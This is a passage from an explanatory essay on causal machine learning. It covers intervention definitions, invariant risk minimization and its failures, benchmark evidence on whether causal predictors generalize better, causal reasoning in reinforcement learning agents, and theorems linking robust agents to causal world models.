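- An action that relates variables in ways the graph rules out isn't an intervention.

Under Sofia's rule, every causal model that fits the observational data also predicts the effects of interventions correctly, so its causal claims can't be tested. To avoid this, one has to give up at least one of the conditions. For example, one can count only perfect interventions and treat any action that has other effects as evidence against the model.

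Another option is to count only the simplest action that has the desired immediate result, but then whether the model is correct depends on what we mean by simple. Suppose there are three places to stand on the left, two of which bring a reward, and three on the right, one of which does. A model that includes only the side and the reward predicts that going left brings a reward two times in three. This is correct if going left means picking one of the three places on that side at random. But if it means walking to the nearest place on the left, and that place happens to be the one without a reward, then going left never brings a reward and the model is wrong.

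The objection applies to any causal model, but it is stronger when a network has chosen the variables. People in a hospital know roughly what it means to give a patient a drug, whereas a learned variable may have no name and no procedure for changing it. Identifying the variable doesn't solve the problem, because the theorems make assumptions about the interventions in the training data but not about other actions people may take later. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a learner can recover the variables as well as the theorems guarantee and still make wrong predictions about new actions. This criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Luigi Gresele, one of the three, also worked on the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues.

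Schölkopf and colleagues had partly anticipated it in 2021, when they wrote that one could argue a causal model is incomplete without a specified set of possible interventions. They suggested aiming for models useful for particular tasks. Jørgensen and colleagues think working scientists often avoid this circularity because their protocols and background knowledge already limit what counts as an intervention.

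I think this answer is right where such protocols exist. In the light tunnel, an intervention on the red light means changing its setting on the control panel, and the experimenters can write that down before they see any images. If a model then makes a wrong prediction, they can't excuse it by redefining the intervention. The objection therefore shows that a researcher who claims to have found causal variables should also say how to change them, not that learned variables can never be causal.

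### Concepts inside language models

Some researchers want to apply the theory to the concepts that a large language model uses. Before it predicts the next word, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that concepts people would recognise may be linearly related to the last of these. If so, the concepts can be treated as z and the hidden states as x, and theorems about linear mixing may apply. Chen and colleagues used their algorithm this way to look for causal features behind a language model's output.

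A language model is in some ways a better test case than the light tunnel. Researchers can record its hidden states exactly, without flicker or camera noise, and can overwrite them to see what changes. But nobody has a list of the true concepts to check the results against, and the algorithm of Chen and colleagues requires the number of concepts, or at least a good estimate of it.

It is also unclear what would count as an intervention on a concept. Jørgensen and colleagues take the example of making a model more honest. Developers could train it on people's ratings of its answers, or have it follow a written set of principles, and either method might also make it more cautious or less helpful. Medical researchers have conventions for deciding whether two treatments are the same, but there are none for interventions on a model's concepts, so anyone making a causal claim about a model's honesty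 has to specify which kind of training they mean and which other traits it may change.

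## Do predictors built on causes hold up better when the data change?

A theorem partly supports Pearl's claim that coping with change requires a causal model. According to the theorem, a predictor that uses only the direct causes of an outcome keeps working when almost anything else changes. But when researchers compared such predictors with ordinary ones on real data, the ordinary ones usually did better, even after the data changed. Both results can be right, because the theorem is about the worst possible change and most of the data sets contain milder ones.

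### Why direct causes are a safe basis for prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the mechanism Y := f(PA, U), which produces the outcome Y from its direct causes PA and noise U. Once the direct causes are known, Y varies only with the noise. An intervention elsewhere in the system may give the direct causes unusual values, but it doesn't change f or the distribution of U. So P(y | pa), the probability of each outcome given its direct causes, stays the same.

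This reasoning holds only if the mechanism for Y stays unchanged and no hidden common cause links the noise to the direct causes. The predictor also needs all of the direct causes, and indirect ones are not a safe substitute. Suppose diet affects blood pressure only through sodium. If food manufacturers take the salt out of their products, predictions based on diet will be wrong, but those based on sodium will still hold.

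Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example that shows how much can be at stake:

X1 := noise with variance σ²
Y := X1 + noise with variance σ²
X2 := Y + noise with variance 1

Here X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect of Y. If σ² is 10, the best linear prediction of Y from both variables is about 0.09 × X1 + 0.91 × X2, with a mean squared error of 0.9. Predicting from X1 alone gives a mean squared error of 10. Suppose someone sets X2 to a million. The prediction from both variables is then off by about 909,000, while the mean squared error of the prediction from X1 alone is still 10. If X2 can take any value, the predictor based on X1 is the only one whose worst-case error is finite. But while X2 behaves as it did in training, its mean squared error is eleven times that of the predictor that uses both variables.

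The guarantee also has a limit. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves that the best predictor based on causes stays the best only for values of the causes that occurred in training. Outside that range, the mechanism may be unchanged, but the training data don't show what it does there.

### Carrying results to another population

Elias Bareinboim and Pearl studied a related problem, which is when the results of an experiment in one population also apply to another. In the simplest case the populations differ only in the distribution of some variable Z that the treatment doesn't affect. Their transport formula is then

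P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

where the star marks the new population. The effect within each group comes from the experiment, and the size of each group comes from the new population.

In the hospital example, a trial would show that 40% of severe patients and 90% of mild ones recover when treated. Suppose only 20% of the patients at a second hospital are severe cases. Before giving anyone the drug, that hospital can calculate that if it treated everyone, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80% would recover, compared with 65% at the first hospital. If it treated no one, 60% would recover, compared with 45% at the first hospital.

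This is poststratification again, and a causal graph shows whether it is valid. Bareinboim and Pearl add marks to the graph to show where the populations differ. If patients at the second hospital also carry a gene that changes how the drug works, the formula gives the wrong answer.

Predicting from direct causes is a special case that needs no reweighting, because the whole relation between the causes and the outcome carries over to the new data. Other relations can carry over too. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts skin cancer from causes and symptoms. One symptom looks different in a population with another skin tone, but another may look the same in both populations. Adding that second symptom to the causes would then make the predictions more accurate and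 no less stable. Using only direct causes is therefore the safe choice for someone who doesn't know what will change, but it is needlessly cautious if they know which symptoms will stay the same.

### Learning to ignore colour

No one has a list of causes for a photograph. Bottou's method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), therefore looks for relations that hold in every set of conditions, or environment. Peters and his colleagues had already done this for ordinary variables by testing which sets of them predict the outcome in the same way in every environment. IRM extends the idea to networks that have to find their own features. In its practical form, training minimises

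Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

R_e is the average error in environment e and Φ is the network's output. The derivative shows whether multiplying every output by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If colour is a better clue in one environment than in another, the best scale for a network that relies on colour is larger in the first. No single scale then minimises the error in both, so the network receives a penalty, weighted by λ.

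Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a predictor that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test.

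| | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary network did much worse than guessing because it had learned to rely on colour, and the colours had swapped. IRM came within about eight points of the ceiling, although nobody had specified that colour was the unreliable clue.

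The test was very severe, however. A predictor that uses colour is right exactly as often as colour agrees with the label, while one that uses shape is right 75% of the time. Shape therefore wins easily when agreement drops to 10%, but colour would have won by five points if agreement had dropped only to 80%. Choosing the stable clue is a bet that the other one will become much less reliable, and the training data don't show whether it will.

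### How the method fails

IRM needs many environments to work reliably. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed a model in which some hidden features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies between environments. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more training environments than varying features. With fewer environments, its solution uses the varying features. In that case, there is even a predictor that uses only the varying features and has a lower training error than the right one. A collection of photographs may have thousands of varying features but only a handful of environments.

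When the mixture isn't linear, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictors satisfy the IRM objective almost perfectly and nearly match the right predictor on the training data, but behave like an ordinary network once the environment is different enough. If the correlations reverse, their accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't show that training will usually find such a predictor, but if it does, the problem can't be detected from the value of the IRM objective.

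Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure in an even simpler setting. They reduced the coloured digits to two yes-or-no inputs, one for shape and one for colour. IRM worked as intended with the original numbers. They then changed the numbers so that shape matched the label 90% of the time, while colour matched it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. All the predictors then followed shape and differed only in their confidence. When the colours reversed, the squared-error loss was 0.18 for a predictor that ignored colour, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical form of IRM. IRM did worst because it relied on colour more than the ordinary predictor did.

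The penalty is at fault because it checks only whether rescaling all the outputs would help. Some predictors that use colour pass this check in every environment, so adding more environments of the same kind doesn't remove them. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these numbers, IRM did about as well as ordinary training.

They also noticed that Arjovsky's group had chosen the original experiment's settings, such as the weight λ, by picking the IRM network that did best across all three environments, including the one with reversed colours. A developer who already had data from the changed conditions could simply train on that data.

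Features can also be stable across all the training environments for non-causal reasons, such as the pictures all being taken in the same way. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) points out that such features may contribute little or nothing to the right answer, and that methods based on stability still give inconsistent results when the data change severely.

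### Comparisons with ordinary training

Two of the four people who proposed IRM soon ran a much larger test of it. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods on seven collections of images. Each collection contains several domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object. They trained each network on all but one of the domains in a collection and tested it on the remaining one.

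With settings chosen using only the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%. Most of the gap between ordinary training and IRM came from one collection, where IRM scored 35.7% and ordinary training 41.2%, so the two methods seem about equal. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen.

On the coloured digits, one of the seven collections, IRM averaged 51.8% over the three environments and ordinary training 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose each method's settings using the test domain, IRM rose to 70.2% and ordinary training to 58.5%. So IRM can find the shape, but good results in training don't identify the settings it needs to do so. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings, and that any way of choosing them depends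 on an assumption about how the new data will relate to the old.

These methods might have failed to find causes that would have helped. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this by choosing the causes by hand. They took 16 prediction tasks about people, in areas such as health, employment and education, where each column of the data has a plain meaning. Using published research, they marked the features that almost certainly affect the outcome as causal, and a wider group as arguably causal.

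One task was to predict whether someone had been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the domains. Of the 25 features, four counted as causal: sex, education, past smoking and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure was one of six anti-causal features, meaning features that diabetes affects.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the old domain and the new one, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, followed by those that used the causal features. In seven tasks, accuracy also dropped clearly more between domains with causal features than with all features. The drop was smaller with causal features only in predicting deaths in hospital, where the model predicted the most common outcome for everyone, which made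 it very stable but of no use to a doctor.

Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. This result was even less expected, because the theory gives most reason to distrust anti-causal features, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain when used alone. Nastl and Hardt also tried IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains, but none did better than an ordinary model with the arguably causal features.

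Part of the explanation is that the full models had more information. For deaths in hospital, the causal model had five features and the full model had 7,491. Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason. Suppose the new domain contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people who are alike in every recorded respect have the same chance of the outcome in both domains. Then the best prediction for each kind of person stays the same, even if it uses features that aren't causes, so it makes sense to use every feature. They say their findings do not contradict the theory, but cast doubt on whether its assumptions hold for data like these.

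### Was it a fair test?

Defenders of the causal approach have replied that the labels were wrong, that the changes were too mild, and that the theory never promised better results on average.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many features labelled causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, including place of birth and race in the income task. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. Since the relation between an outcome and its full set of causes should be stable, the researchers concluded that either the labels were wrong or there were hidden common causes.

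This may well be correct, but it could shield the theory from any evidence. If a feature is no longer called a cause whenever its relation to the outcome changes, then causes are stable by definition. The labels do have some independent support. The learner in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023, later revised), which looks for stable relations, selected more of the labelled causes than its ordinary counterpart on four of six of these datasets. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none clearly beat the full set, so relabelling a few features is unlikely to change the result.

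The exceptions were all in a task that involved predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Models did better in the new domain without the feature for the skill being tested, although that skill is clearly a cause of the outcome. Social scientists would find this less strange than machine learning researchers do. The effect of a cause can differ from place to place. For example, smaller classes seem to have helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California.

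Hidden common causes are a better explanation than wrong labels. Machlanski and colleagues note that data sets rarely include every cause of an outcome. If the missing causes differ between domains, the relation between the outcome and the recorded causes will differ too. Such cases don't contradict the theorem, because its conditions don't hold in them, but its guarantee therefore doesn't apply to most tables of data about people.

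The second reply, about mild changes, is stronger. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a benchmark can reveal the benefit of causal features only if the relation between the unstable features and the outcome reverses, or at least becomes much weaker, in the new domain. One sign that a benchmark lacks such a change is that the models that do best in the old domain also do best in the new one. In that case, the features that help in training still help in the new domain, so a method that discards some of them will probably do worse.

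Machlanski and colleagues made the same point with simulated data:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

In the simulation, x is called the causal feature and r the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. A model with all the features did better when s was also 1 in the test, but a model with x alone did better when s was −1. I think this example proves less than it seems to, because the equation computes y from r. If the equation is read as a structural causal model, r is a direct cause of y, and its effect reverses when s is −1. So the simulation shows the benefit of relying on features whose effects stay stable, and x was stable by design.

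The third reply, about averages, follows from the theorem itself, by which no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the one built on causes if interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the strongest form of the claim, that without causal assumptions no algorithm can cope with every possible change of environment. This is hard to dispute, but few systems need to cope with every possible change. A benchmark measures accuracy after one particular change, and someone might reasonably decline protection against all changes if it lowered accuracy by several points.

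### Causes as a guide

In several more recent studies, causal knowledge helps more when it guides how a predictor uses features other than the causes than when it simply excludes them.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained a system on patients aged up to 75 and tested it on older ones. The system predicted well for the older patients when given only the direct causes of the outcome. A version given all the variables did better still, and beat IRM and other rival methods in most cases. This agrees with Nastl and Hardt's findings, although the critical care system was designed to use causes alone.

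*CAFE* (2026) describes a program that builds new features for tables of data, using an approximate causal graph as a hint about which combinations to try. When the researchers changed the inputs but left the mechanisms alone, its performance fell three to four times less than the strongest correlational methods' did. They also ran three tests on American census data, training on California and testing on Texas, training on California and testing on Ohio, and training on 2014 and testing on 2018. The program kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance. In two of these tests, one of the correlational methods did worse than using the raw data with no new features. The census results are more impressive than the controlled test, which favours the causal approach by design.

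Researchers can find causes inside a language model by intervening on it, so they don't need to rely on expert opinion. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) compares ways to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct. Features that the model actually uses to solve the task were the most reliable predictors when the prompts changed, because a feature that merely accompanies a correct answer may stop doing so on a different kind of prompt.

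Kostin and colleagues considered a developer with plenty of old data and a few labelled examples from the new population. The developer can use causal knowledge to draw up a short list of candidate predictors, at least one of which should work in the new population, and the new examples help to choose between them. In linear problems with d features, reaching an excess error of ε normally takes a number of new examples proportional to d/ε, so an error ten times smaller takes ten times as many. In favourable cases, the list reduces this to a number proportional to d, which does not grow as the target error shrinks.

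A learner can use n new examples to tell k candidates apart only if the candidates' errors differ by at least around log(k)/n. Kostin and colleagues prove that below this level no algorithm can reliably benefit from the list of candidates. Large changes in the mechanisms create large gaps in error, so causal knowledge helps most after a large change. When the change is small, the candidates predict almost equally well, so choosing the right one gains little.

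### Could varied data do the same job?

A rival explanation is that networks cope with change because their training data are large and varied, and that causal models have little to do with it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that their ordinary networks beat the published results of specialised methods on four collections of pictures. They suspected that the reasons were larger networks, careful tuning, more complete use of the data and strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each picture). They did not test these factors separately, so their study can't show how much each contributed.

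The coloured digits show why it might help to vary the relation between colour and label, rather than just add pictures. Suppose we collected pictures from many environments in which the agreement between colour and label ranged evenly from 10% to 90%. In the pooled data, colour would match the label half the time, so it would be useless as a clue. A model trained in the ordinary way would learn to go by shape and could reach 75% accuracy in every environment. But a million more pictures from the two original environments wouldn't help, because colour would still match the label about 85% of the time.

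Arjovsky and his colleagues accepted much of this. Their paper ends with a conversation between two imaginary students, who agree that ordinary training could learn stable relations if a perfect predictor exists and the data come from a great many environments. IRM was meant to learn these relations from only two environments.

There is some evidence from tabular data that variety matters. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines which data sets are best for training a general model for use on other tables. The number of columns predicted success far better than any other property, including the number of rows. Removing columns from a data set about colleges also tended to hurt performance more than removing rows. But these results concern transfer to new tables, and a model that transfers well could still fail when a relation within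 one table reverses.

I don't think variety is a complete alternative to the causal explanation, because it works by doing some of what an intervention does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe data augmentation as a way of removing features. A developer who recolours every digit at random carries out do(colour), which breaks any link between colour and label. The network needs no causal graph to benefit, but the developer has to know that colour shouldn't matter. Recolouring photographs of ripe and unripe tomatoes in the same way would remove the network's best clue to ripeness.

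Data from many sources can break spurious links without anyone having to identify them. This is an advantage over a hand-drawn causal graph, and it counts against the claim that robustness requires an explicit causal model. For agents that choose actions, a theorem does connect robustness to having learned a causal model, but that model can be implicit. However, no one can collect data from conditions that have never occurred, such as a policy that no government has tried.

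### Which changes does the critique predict?

Whether a predictor built on causes does better depends mostly on what changed. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) separates three versions of the coloured digits for this reason. In one, the label affects the colour. In another, a common cause affects both. In the third, the inputs change but P(y | x) doesn't, so a network that has learned P(y | x) well should still predict well.

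| What changes | Example | Which predictor should do better |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | More of the patients are severely ill | One that uses everything |
| An unstable clue gets slightly worse | Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, down from 85% | One that uses everything |
| An unstable clue reverses, or someone sets it | Colour agrees with the label 10% of the time | One that uses only causes |
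| The mechanism for the outcome, or a hidden cause of it | The manufacturer alters the drug | Neither has a guarantee |
| The causes take values never seen in training | All the new patients are older than any of the old ones | Neither has a guarantee |

Pearl's critique predicts the failures in the third row, and the evidence there supports it. It gives no reason to expect ordinary networks to do worse than causal predictors in the first two rows, which seem to describe most of the benchmarks. In the last two rows, a causal model can help people see what has gone wrong, but they will need new data to fix it.

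Changes of the third kind are especially likely when people act on a prediction. Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods may yet prove useful in one such case, using hospital records to predict who would die of pneumonia outside hospital. Doctors give more intensive care to patients who seem most at risk, so patients with a dangerous condition can have good survival rates in the records. If a hospital used those records to decide whom to send home, it could send home patients who need that extra care to survive.

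## Can a network that acts learn the effects of its actions?

Pearl placed deep learning at association, the first level of his causal hierarchy. Ferenc Huszár objected that Pearl had ignored reinforcement learning, where the data include the results of a program's own interventions. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl's co-author on *The Book of Why* asked him whether reinforcement learning lets a machine reach the second level. Pearl agreed that it trains machines on interventions, but put them only at "level one and three-fourths".

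He gave two reasons for holding back the last quarter. A program that has played many games of chess may have learned that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but it can't infer anything about a third move that it hasn't tried. It also can't combine what it has learned about actions A and B to predict what will happen if it does both, which he said would require a causal model.

### Whose actions are in the data?

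*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attempts to combine the two fields, notes that an agent can sometimes estimate the effects of its actions directly. In the hospital example, a program that assigned the treatment itself by coin toss would find the treatment's true effect. A program that learned from records of the doctors' treatment choices and their results, without data on how sick each patient was, would be misled.

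Pearl's point about untried moves is too strong. A network computes a move's score from the position on the board instead of looking it up in a stored list, so it can score moves it has never made. Most positions in the middle of a chess game are new, and a program that couldn't score untried moves would play very badly. But a network's scores are only likely to be good for moves that resemble ones it has tried.

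His point about combinations is harder to answer. Suppose the program assigns drug A at random, and some of the patients already take drug B. Its records include how patients on both drugs fare. The program can use them to reliably predict what would happen if everyone took both drugs only if nothing hidden affects both who takes B and who recovers. Experiments that randomize only A can't test this causal assumption.

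### Learning to experiment

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to investigate causal systems it had not encountered in training. Each system had five variables, and each variable was the sum of its direct causes, some with a minus sign, plus a little noise. There are 59,049 such systems, and the researchers kept 408 for testing. The network could never observe one of the five variables, which had no causes of its own and so could act as a hidden confounder.

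At each of the first four steps, the agent chose a variable, which the environment set to 5, and saw the values of the others. At the fifth step, the environment set one variable to −5, and the agent had to pick the variable that would now have the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and just avoiding the variable at −5 earns 0. To do better, an agent has to know which variables affect which. The network's parameters stayed fixed during the test, so it had to work out each new system from what it saw in the first four steps. Training a network on many problems until it can learn about a new one this way is called meta-learning.

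The researchers trained several versions of the agent on different kinds of data. One version never intervened and could only observe cases in which a variable it chose happened to equal 5. They compared it with a calculation that used every correlation in the system perfectly but treated the final intervention as an observation. The agent earned more reward (p = 0.00006). Its advantage came entirely from questions in which the variable set to −5 had causes of its own, where setting a variable differs from observing it.

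This result is consistent with the limit claim because the training supplied the missing information. Every training episode ended with an intervention, and the agent learned the outcome from its reward. The researchers also put the variables in a fixed order and allowed arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, so the agent could learn the direction of causation once and apply it to every new system.

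The version that could intervene did only slightly better overall (p = 0.06). It did much better (p = 0.00001) when the hidden variable confounded the variable in the question, which is where interventions should help in theory. Agents that chose their own interventions also earned more reward than agents that intervened at random, so they had learned which experiments were worth doing.

A third version answered counterfactual questions. It had to pick the variable that would have been highest in the last step of the investigation if the environment had set a different variable, this time to −5. It earned more than the version that answered questions about interventions (p = 0.00002), but only when several variables tied for the highest average and the noise determined which was highest. These counterfactuals have definite answers because the noise is additive, so an agent can recover it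 by subtraction. The same skill would not help with the severely ill patient who died after treatment, because the data in that case fit more than one mechanism.

The experiment partly answers Pearl's first reason. Before the question, the agent had only set variables in the new system to 5, so it had to infer the effect of setting one to −5. This inference is modest because every effect in these systems is proportional to its cause. Dasgupta and colleagues did not test combined interventions.

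### Learning from recordings of experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a program could learn to experiment just by studying records of experiments run by others. They again used five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. In the recordings, an expert program set each variable in turn, worked out the graph from the results, and then took the best action for raising whichever variable the task named. During training, the learner took no actions and only learned to predict the expert's next action, a method known as behavioural cloning.

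D never affected E in the recordings, even indirectly, but in the test it was the strongest influence on E, which the agent had to raise. An agent that had only memorised which variables affect E would have left D alone. The trained agents carried out the experiments, used the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward.

Simpler rules can also do well in this task, so the researchers compared the agents' choices with four of them. One rule repeats the action that produced the highest value of E during the experiments. Another picks the action that changed E the most and reverses it if it lowered E. The other two use correlations. The agents' choices matched the best strategy significantly more often than they matched any of these rules. Further tests showed that the agents had to intervene in the new system themselves to succeed, rather than just observe it.

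A second experiment had ten variables, but only five mattered in any episode, and a cue showed the agent which five. When given combinations of five that had never appeared in the recordings, the agents learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the rest alone.

Lampinen and colleagues also used a game in which the agent saw coloured shapes as pixels and had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. Agents learned the game more readily if they also had to predict written explanations of each result during training. In one set of recordings, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards alone could not show which feature mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unusual shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. A language model given worked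 examples with explanations could also find the right feature.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations might provide the reference to the world outside the data that Pearl found missing in 2018. They add that the data in a scientific paper do not become observational when someone reads the paper instead of writing it. This is a good argument against the description claim, which treats learning from a fixed set of data as learning from observational data. It does not count against the limit claim, because the recordings contained the results of interventions and the agents could intervene again in the test.

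The conditions were favourable, however. The graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and the supply of recordings was unlimited. The recordings also included the experiments the expert used to discover each graph, so the learner could have worked out everything the expert knew.

### When a model treats its own choices as evidence

Most human experts know things that no recording shows. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a game to explain why this causes trouble. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize plays many times, and a model learns to predict the sequence of choices and results. The expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize, so the model learns that the chosen box contains the prize, which is correct as a prediction about the expert.

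Now the model plays by itself, without information about where the prize is. It picks a box at random, because each box has a probability of one half in its data. If it picks box 1, it then predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the true probability is one half. The model treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, which the expert's choice was only because the expert knew where the prize was. It uses P(prize | box 1), which is 1, but the correct probability is P(prize | do(box 1)), which is 0.5. The location of the prize is a confounder because it affects both the choice and the result in the recordings.

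A model trained on the hospital's records without severity would make the same mistake. In those records, 80% of untreated patients are mild cases, so after withholding treatment from someone, the model would infer that the patient was probably a mild case. It would predict a 60% chance of recovery, but the true figure for patients it leaves untreated is 45%.

The error can grow over time. In another example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If the model plays machine 3 and loses, the odds that machine 3 is the best should fall to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But a model that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it also multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1), so they double after a loss.

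Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds each. A model that treated its choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of the runs. When the researchers treated its past choices as interventions, the model tried more of the machines and ended up playing mostly the best one in all three runs. This takes a small change to the calculation, which leaves out the factor of six so that the model learns only from what its actions led to.

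Counterfactual teaching is a proposed method for building this into a network. The learner acts, and the expert then reveals what it would have done at that point. Training penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the episode continues from the action the learner actually took. Because the learner's actions don't depend on the expert's hidden knowledge, the network learns not to treat them as evidence about that knowledge.

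This requires an expert who is available during training. If the learner has only recordings and chooses an action that the expert didn't, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording doesn't help, because the prize may have been in a different box in that one. Even a collection that contained every possible sequence would have this problem, so the learner needs some assumption about what the expert knew. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues described building in such assumptions as an open problem. The danger is small when the learner's own observations reveal most of what the expert knew, as in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues.

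### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

The agents in these experiments may have learned something like a causal model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that can cope with enough kinds of change must have learned such a model.

An agent's regret is how much less it earns on average than the best possible decisions would earn. The agent's environment changes through interventions on its variables. Someone may set a variable to a fixed value, alter it by a rule such as adding 2, or choose at random between several such changes. The agent is told which change has occurred but gets no chance to practise. If its regret is zero after every change of this kind, its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its payoff. If its regret is small, they are enough to work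 out an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret and which may lack some of the weaker arrows.

The proof works by finding the points where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose X is whether patients have taken a tablet and Y is whether they have a headache. The agent decides, without seeing the patient, whether to give a painkiller. The painkiller is worth 1 to a patient with a headache and −1 to a patient without one. We know these payoffs but not whether the tablet causes headaches.

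1. We tell the agent that everyone has taken the tablet, do(X = 1), and it gives the painkiller. A headache must therefore be more likely than not, but we can't yet tell how likely.
2. We look for a change that leads to the opposite decision and has a known payoff. Curing all headaches, do(Y = 0), will do, because the painkiller is then worth −1.
3. We mix the two changes, so that the first happens with probability q and the second otherwise. We raise q from 0 until the agent starts to give the painkiller. Suppose this happens at q = 0.625.
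4. At that point the two decisions must be equally good. If p is the probability of a headache after the tablet, then 0.625 × (2p − 1) − 0.375 = 0, so p is 0.8.
5. We repeat the procedure for do(X = 0). If the answer differs from 0.8, the tablet affects headaches, and we draw an arrow from X to Y.

In larger systems, the procedure starts with the variables that affect the payoff directly and works back through their causes. It doesn't use any information about the agent's internals, so the result holds for any design and any method of training. Observing a single yes-or-no decision under many different changes is enough to show how variables that the agent can't see affect each other.

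Richens and Everitt tried a version of this procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which affected the other. When they allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in value between its two options, the procedure correctly identified which variable was the cause about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were calculations with errors added, not trained networks, so the experiment shows that the procedure tolerates imperfect agents but doesn't test whether training produces agents good enough for it.

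The theorem also implies that no training method can guarantee low regret after all these changes if the training data fit both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" and nothing else favours one over the other. An agent with such a guarantee would reveal the direction of causation, which the data don't determine. The limit claim therefore applies to what agents can reliably do as well as to the questions they can answer.

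But the theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable that influences its payoff, including those it can't observe. It is compatible with the finding that ordinary predictors usually beat causal ones on real data, because those predictors faced only one or a few mild changes, which an agent can handle without a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the model.

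They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. Image recognition meets this condition, but most reinforcement learning does not, because the agent acts to change its surroundings. They think the proof can be extended to such cases.

### Agents that pursue long-term goals

A second theorem deals with agents that do change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that sees the complete state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. By a world model, they mean the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. The agent faces goals made up of as many as n steps, and it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine every probability P in the world model to within

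√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose the true probability is 50% and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent. If it can handle goals of 101 steps, its choices reveal the probability to within 10 percentage points. With 401 steps, the margin of error falls to 5 points. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches goals. Imagine a robot that will push a sticky door 100 times. It can choose the goal that the door opens at most r times or the goal that it opens more than r times. A good agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. If it switches at around r = 70, the door must open on about 70% of pushes.

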